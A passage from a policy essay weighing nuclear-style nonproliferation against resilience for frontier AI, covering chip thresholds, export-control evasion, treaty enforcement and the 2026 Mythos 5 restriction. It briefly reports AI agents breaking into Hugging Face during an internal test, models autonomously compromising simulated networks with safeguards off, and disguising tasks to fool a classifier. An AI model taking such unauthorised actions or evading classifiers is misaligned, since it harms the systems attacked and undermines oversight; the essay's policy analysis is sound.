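These are tests on real hardware or designs for it, but a method that works on a single chip may not work in a data centre with 100,000. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a user might disguise a forbidden task to fool the software that classifies it. Because running a model needs relatively few chips, inspectors could also be confident only if they monitored nearly all the relevant clusters. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe simpler checks that governments could introduce in about a year to confirm where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Baker's condition about engineering is therefore partly met. Prototypes exist, but no rival government has tried out a system based on this work in a working data centre.

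### A threshold that shrinks

The following example is illustrative. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations and that each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40 per cent of an H100's top speed. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so the developer needs:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

Koopmanschap and Barten think a million or so chips worldwide might remain untraced. That would be enough for more than 30 such runs. The chips are probably scattered among many small owners, but a comparable gap of 30 significant quantities in a country's plutonium accounts would cause a crisis.

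Better algorithms and data also reduce the number of operations needed for the same result. If efficiency triples every year, the developer needs about 9,600 chips after one year, slightly too few for satellites to find reliably, and about 1,100 after three. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium is still 8 kilograms, and although a skilled designer may need less than that for a bomb, a twenty-seventh of it would not be enough.

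| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed now | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 29,000 | 14,500 | 3,600 |
| 3 times | 29,000 | 9,600 | 1,100 |
| 6 times | 29,000 | 4,800 | 130 |
| 10 times | 29,000 | 2,900 | 29 |

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the median at about ten, but its individual estimates run from 2 to 400, and it calls its method quite unreliable. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its headline figure on subjective weights for different levels of capability, and its median is 16. Tripling is therefore a fairly cautious assumption. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most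 of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help large training runs more than small ones, so someone with a small hidden cluster may gain less than the table implies.

Defenders can answer that regulators may lower the threshold as efficiency improves. If waiting would be dangerous, the draft treaty lets the head of its technical body do so immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree. But a lower threshold covers many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to develop dangerous AI, so they would also restrict research into better algorithms. The NPT has needed no such limit on physics research, because no research has made 8 grams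 of plutonium as dangerous as 8 kilograms.

A given ability gets cheaper to train over time, but the most advanced models get more expensive and harder to hide. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest training run in three years will use 125 times as much compute as today's. Sastry and colleagues conclude that the value of chip controls depends on whether the danger lies in having the best model or one that is good enough. If the worry is superintelligence, controls on the largest clusters may stay useful for as long as more compute makes better models. If the worry is a fixed ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, controls only delay its spread, and governments have to use the delay to prepare. Horowitz and Kahn similarly think export controls give a country time before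 its competitors catch up.

### What the controls on China have achieved

American export controls are the largest test so far of whether anyone can withhold chips, and Chinese companies have clearly found ways around them. Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026) describes how these companies stayed close to the American frontier by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting chips in data centres just outside China, and training their models on the answers of American ones. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

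Chip smuggling supports the critics' case, but chip rental mostly shows a gap in the rules. A rented chip stays in a building whose owner can cut off the customer's access. Sastry and colleagues call this being "excludable". According to Parekh, the US government and the leading American AI companies moved to close all three routes at once in November 2026.

China has found it much harder to make a substitute. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has roughly 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. They worked largely from satellite images, which shows how visible sites of this size are. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia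 is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. The concentration of chipmaking may be temporary, as Horowitz and Kahn argue, but it could last through most of the period that today's proposals are meant for.

Huawei's documentation nonetheless indicates that the servers at Horinger are designed mainly for training and running large models, Cottier and Bye report. Running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a country cut off from Nvidia could probably still run the models it has.

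The gap between American and Chinese models is also much smaller than the gap in chips. Parekh puts the American lead at three to six months, and up to nine. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper end. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures are a rough guide to how far freely downloadable models trail the frontier, though neither source measures open-weight models separately. If the gap widens, chip controls will be part of the reason, but it will be hard to tell how much they contributed because American companies are also restricting access to their models' answers.

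A lag of less than a year is a serious problem for a treaty based on chips. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that developers have already released, so their draft limits only large modifications to existing models. A country that obeyed every limit on chips could still download the weights from somebody else's training run a few months later, unless the treaty also stopped developers from publishing them.

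## Whether states would enforce it, and whether resilience would work better

A treaty that limited both chips and published weights would need governments to agree on the danger and act against any country that cheated. Many critics doubt that governments would do so. Some would rather prepare society for harm from AI, because they assume dangerous models will spread whatever governments do.

### What governments agree on

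Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued from nuclear history that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and on how to define it. In June 2023 he saw no such agreement about AI, because nobody had established a credible path by which it could destroy the world. Afina and Lewis made their remark about the lack of hard evidence in the same month, three months after GPT-4's release.

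The evidence on hacking is now much firmer. Britain's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and lets models attack them. In April 2026 a model took over a small, weakly defended one for the first time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the institute, reports that by December two OpenAI models had compromised the hardest network in every run they completed. They had no human help, and the designers had not planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The test therefore doesn't show what a customer could do with the public versions, or how the models would fare against an alert security team.

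Results like these do much to establish a credible threat, but governments still define that threat differently. In June, American officials worried that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence agencies would misuse the best models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warns that AI could escape human control. Countries have reason to negotiate over a threat they share, but fear of a rival is a reason to stay ahead of that rival. Darren Jones, a former British minister, called for a multinational treaty in September 2026. Even he described a debate ranging from "the end of humanity" to claims of marketing hype, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

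Neither of the autumn's two main political initiatives is an agreement on binding controls. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is a set of voluntary commitments that companies made to President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments may improve how American companies behave, but they don't bind China.

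Burnham's international proposal has not yet produced an agreement. On 30 November he urged nations to accept that humans must always retain control over AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants the G20, which includes the United States and China, to reach a deal in 2027, though G20 agreements normally have no legal force. His "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also sees a technical problem with promising control, because it finds no reliable proof that today's safety methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

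### Inspectors without police

States may not punish a violator even when they agree on the danger. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) examines one case from the IAEA and two from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has a similar structure.

After whistleblowers exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA inspected it, found a violation and reported Iran to the UN Security Council. Sanctions led Iran to negotiate. Under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran cut back its programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew two years later, under a new president. When Wasil wrote, the other parties were still trying to save the deal. UN sanctions returned in 2025, the same year Israel and the United States struck Iran.

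The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Russia shielded Syria from harsher measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia faced American sanctions and lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council, but the organisation opened no official investigation. It could send inspectors to any member at 12 hours' notice if another member asked for a "challenge inspection", but no member had ever asked for one.

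The fate of violators in these cases depended on what the great powers wanted. An AI agency would find enforcement even harder, because it would have to start with American and Chinese companies, whose governments can both veto Security Council action. The IAEA does most of its safeguards work in countries without a veto. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent. The Council could not have enforced those either, but each side knew that if it was caught violating them, the other could resume building missiles.

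Wasil still thinks inspections are worth having, because they give other governments information from a body those governments trust. He also thinks an agreement would only have to hold back advanced AI long enough for researchers to learn how to control it.

The critics disagree about how well the IAEA has done. In a 2023 commentary for the Hudson Institute, Watson wrote that if the alarmists are right about AI and choose an IAEA-style solution, "then we're already doomed". Afina and Lewis think the nuclear regime is a good one but doesn't suit software. They call the IAEA's safeguards "extraordinarily successful", except in Iraq in the late 1980s, and credit the agency with helping to reverse most of the violations it found, though not North Korea's.

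Part of this disagreement is about what counts as success. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the world has survived each addition. Limiting AI to nine projects would be a complete failure if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could be fatal, but a great success if the worry is how many criminals and governments have a dangerous tool.

### A treaty that began as a picket fence

Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, read the same history more hopefully in a 2023 article for Asterisk. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The NPT of 1968 did little at first to prevent this. Robichaud compared it to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". France and China refused to join, as did several countries with active weapons programmes.

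Other states strengthened the regime after each shock. India's test in 1974 prompted exporters to list the items they would sell only under safeguards, and to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The treaty grew from 46 members to 91 by 1975. The Additional Protocol was the response to Iraq's secret programme, and about 140 states had accepted it when Robichaud wrote. He concludes that supporters of AI rules should not despair if the first ones look weak, because rules can get stronger if there are enough warning signs.

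Drexel and Depp had already objected that AI would not allow so much time. In *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (Foreign Policy, 2023), they called building such an institution fast enough "likely a pipe dream". The dates support them. States took 29 years to get from the NPT to the Additional Protocol of 1997, while AI models took eight months to get from the British institute's weakly defended network to its hardest one. With AI, shocks may also come faster and governments may respond faster, but the NPT's supporters had a signed treaty to strengthen, and AI has no equivalent yet.

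Robichaud also thinks the regime worked mainly because most countries that could have built a bomb decided against it. The United States and the Soviet Union made that easier by protecting allies that didn't build one. A country that gives up advanced AI loses much more than a weapon, so its protector would also have to offer something of economic value, most obviously reliable access to its own models.

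### Preparing for the spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should put most of their effort into resilience rather than nonproliferation. They use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits how many actors can get powerful AI, including export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades while people stay in control of it.

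They argue first that knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and even the cost of the best models is insignificant to a government or a rich company. Keeping the number of developers small would therefore take unprecedented international coordination.

Enforcement would also have to become harsher as training got cheaper, and criminals would ignore licences anyway. Kapoor and Narayanan took this argument further in a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, replying to Derek Thompson's claim that AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary measures. They regard export controls on chips as modest, but ineffective at keeping dangerous abilities from the public while open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. To keep those abilities from the public, a government would have to restrict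 open models and even paid access to closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of extraordinary measures where they would stop, and whether they would want officials to approve every release or restrict where AI researchers may travel.

Kapoor and Narayanan cite the American government's attempt to control encryption software, which it feared would help criminals. The government restricted exports and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The case shows that officials can exaggerate a danger, but not that they are exaggerating the danger of AI now. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that the nuclear regime did not need rebuilding every few years once it was in place. Robichaud's history suggests that it did need major repairs,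 but decades apart.

They also object that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint. If someone steals a model's weights, or a breakthrough makes training much cheaper, a society that relied on keeping models scarce has no other defence ready. Limiting the number of developers also concentrates the market. When thousands of products run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at the few remaining companies would have the deep access that safety research requires.

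The chokepoint argument is persuasive against relying on nonproliferation alone, but less persuasive against combining it with other defences, as most people who want an AI agency presumably would.

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They cite cybersecurity, where programs that search for software flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download. Attackers could use them, but so could defenders, who know their own systems better. Companies also paid outsiders to report flaws and got better at fixing them. The two want governments to extend this work to schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, with AI-assisted testing and rewards for experts who find weaknesses. They don't expect a smooth transition, noting that 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline in the early days of the internet.

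In biosecurity, they would concentrate on what an attacker must do after getting advice from a model, which is to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and apply practical skills. They propose better screening of orders for synthetic biology products, tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts look for gaps in the defences by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. Much of this resembles nuclear inspection, because it moves the chokepoint from the model to the laboratory, where there are physical goods to count. But DNA synthesis is far cheaper and more widespread than uranium enrichment, so these controls will probably let more through.

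### What a few months are worth

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if future AI is a superintelligence, nonproliferation is an appealing approach and "possibly even a necessary one", since governments could watch a handful of developers. They also accept that some of their own measures, such as encouraging competition through open releases, might make a superintelligence harder to control, so they want governments to pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course. They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent, but their argument gives a reader who finds it plausible little reason to reject the agency that OpenAI's founders proposed.

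They also concede that testing models before release can give defenders time, and that restricting access may help in the short run. Their own theory suggests that this time is very valuable, because they expect organisations to take years or decades to adopt new technology and observe that an attacker can skip that process. A hospital that must repair its network would therefore move more slowly than a criminal with a new model.

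Suppose a hospital needs ten months to fix the flaws that a new model can exploit. If anyone can use the model from the first day, the hospital is exposed for ten months. If only defenders can use it for the first six months, and the hospital starts work at once, the hospital is exposed for four. If it waits until the six months are over to start, it is still exposed for ten. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that a restriction is wasted if defenders don't use the time to prepare, but without a restriction they may not be ready in time. Even four months of exposure might be too long if the threat is an engineered pandemic, which could kill millions before anyone recovered.

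Governments have so far done little to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of organisations to act on warnings, whereas a president can restrict an AI company alone. Critics' doubts about the political will for a treaty therefore apply to resilience too, although each country can at least start without a rival's consent. After the December tests, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), but that advice won't help a hospital that can't pay for the repairs.

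### The restriction on Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government abruptly tried to apply nonproliferation to finished models when it barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and did not describe the security concern in detail. It did not affect Anthropic's other models.

Before the order, Kapoor and Narayanan had listed three signs of an extraordinary measure: it responds to anticipated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The order has all three. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

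The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June in return for Anthropic's agreement to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Sobhan reports that the department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) adds that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, at first with reduced usage limits.

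For about two weeks, the order kept Mythos 5 even from the defenders who would have benefited most from it, as Kapoor and Narayanan would have predicted. It also annoyed allies. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, argues that it treated them as adversaries and made them more eager to have their own AI. Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 such projects. Most of these projects must have begun before June, but a government that has suddenly lost access has more reason to continue. Washington persuaded allies to forgo nuclear weapons by promising protection they could count on, whereas the order made American AI look unreliable.

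The episode is a poor test of an international regime, however. It lasted 18 days, involved one company, and was a reaction to one reported jailbreak. Nobody had negotiated it with other countries or planned how defenders would use the time.

### Drug regulators, airlines and climate panels

Afina and Lewis would rather copy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with staged launches, audits and risk assessments before a product reaches the market. A rule about launches would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they did so during an internal test. The FDA supervises clinical trials, so an AI regulator could supervise testing too. But it would have no authority over a foreign developer whose weights anyone can download. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, but nobody can list everything a general model will do.

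In their AI Frontiers article, Horowitz and Kahn prefer "practical, sector-specific governance". For example, a medical regulator would assess AI in hospitals, and a financial regulator would assess AI in banks. This suits most commercial uses, but it doesn't cover a criminal asking a chatbot for help at home, because that use falls outside any sector.

Countries enforce civil aviation rules across borders without the Security Council. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, sets standards and audits national authorities, which certify aircraft and airlines. Countries can refuse entry to airlines from states that fall short of the standards. An AI version could keep unsafe products out of large markets, but it would put little pressure on developers who give their models away. The aviation convention also excludes military aircraft, and governments would probably want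 the same exemption for military AI.

Afina and Lewis prefer the climate panel as an international model, but it only assesses evidence and has no control over what states do. The UN's new scientific panel on AI could help produce the agreement on the danger that Stewart thought necessary, though governments have been approving climate reports since 1990 while emissions kept rising. Afina and Lewis also mention the International Telecommunication Union, whose members revise binding rules on radio at regular conferences. States have a strong incentive to follow those rules because interference spoils everyone's signals, whereas a state that secretly trains a powerful model may expect to gain from it.

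Rules on state conduct, such as the pledge on influence operations that Klyman and Piliero propose for Washington and Beijing, avoid the need to inspect models because each government promises not to do certain things with AI and the other watches for the effects. Such a pledge can work only if victims can tell who attacked them. It does not cover criminals or accidents, and it would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were not acting for any government.
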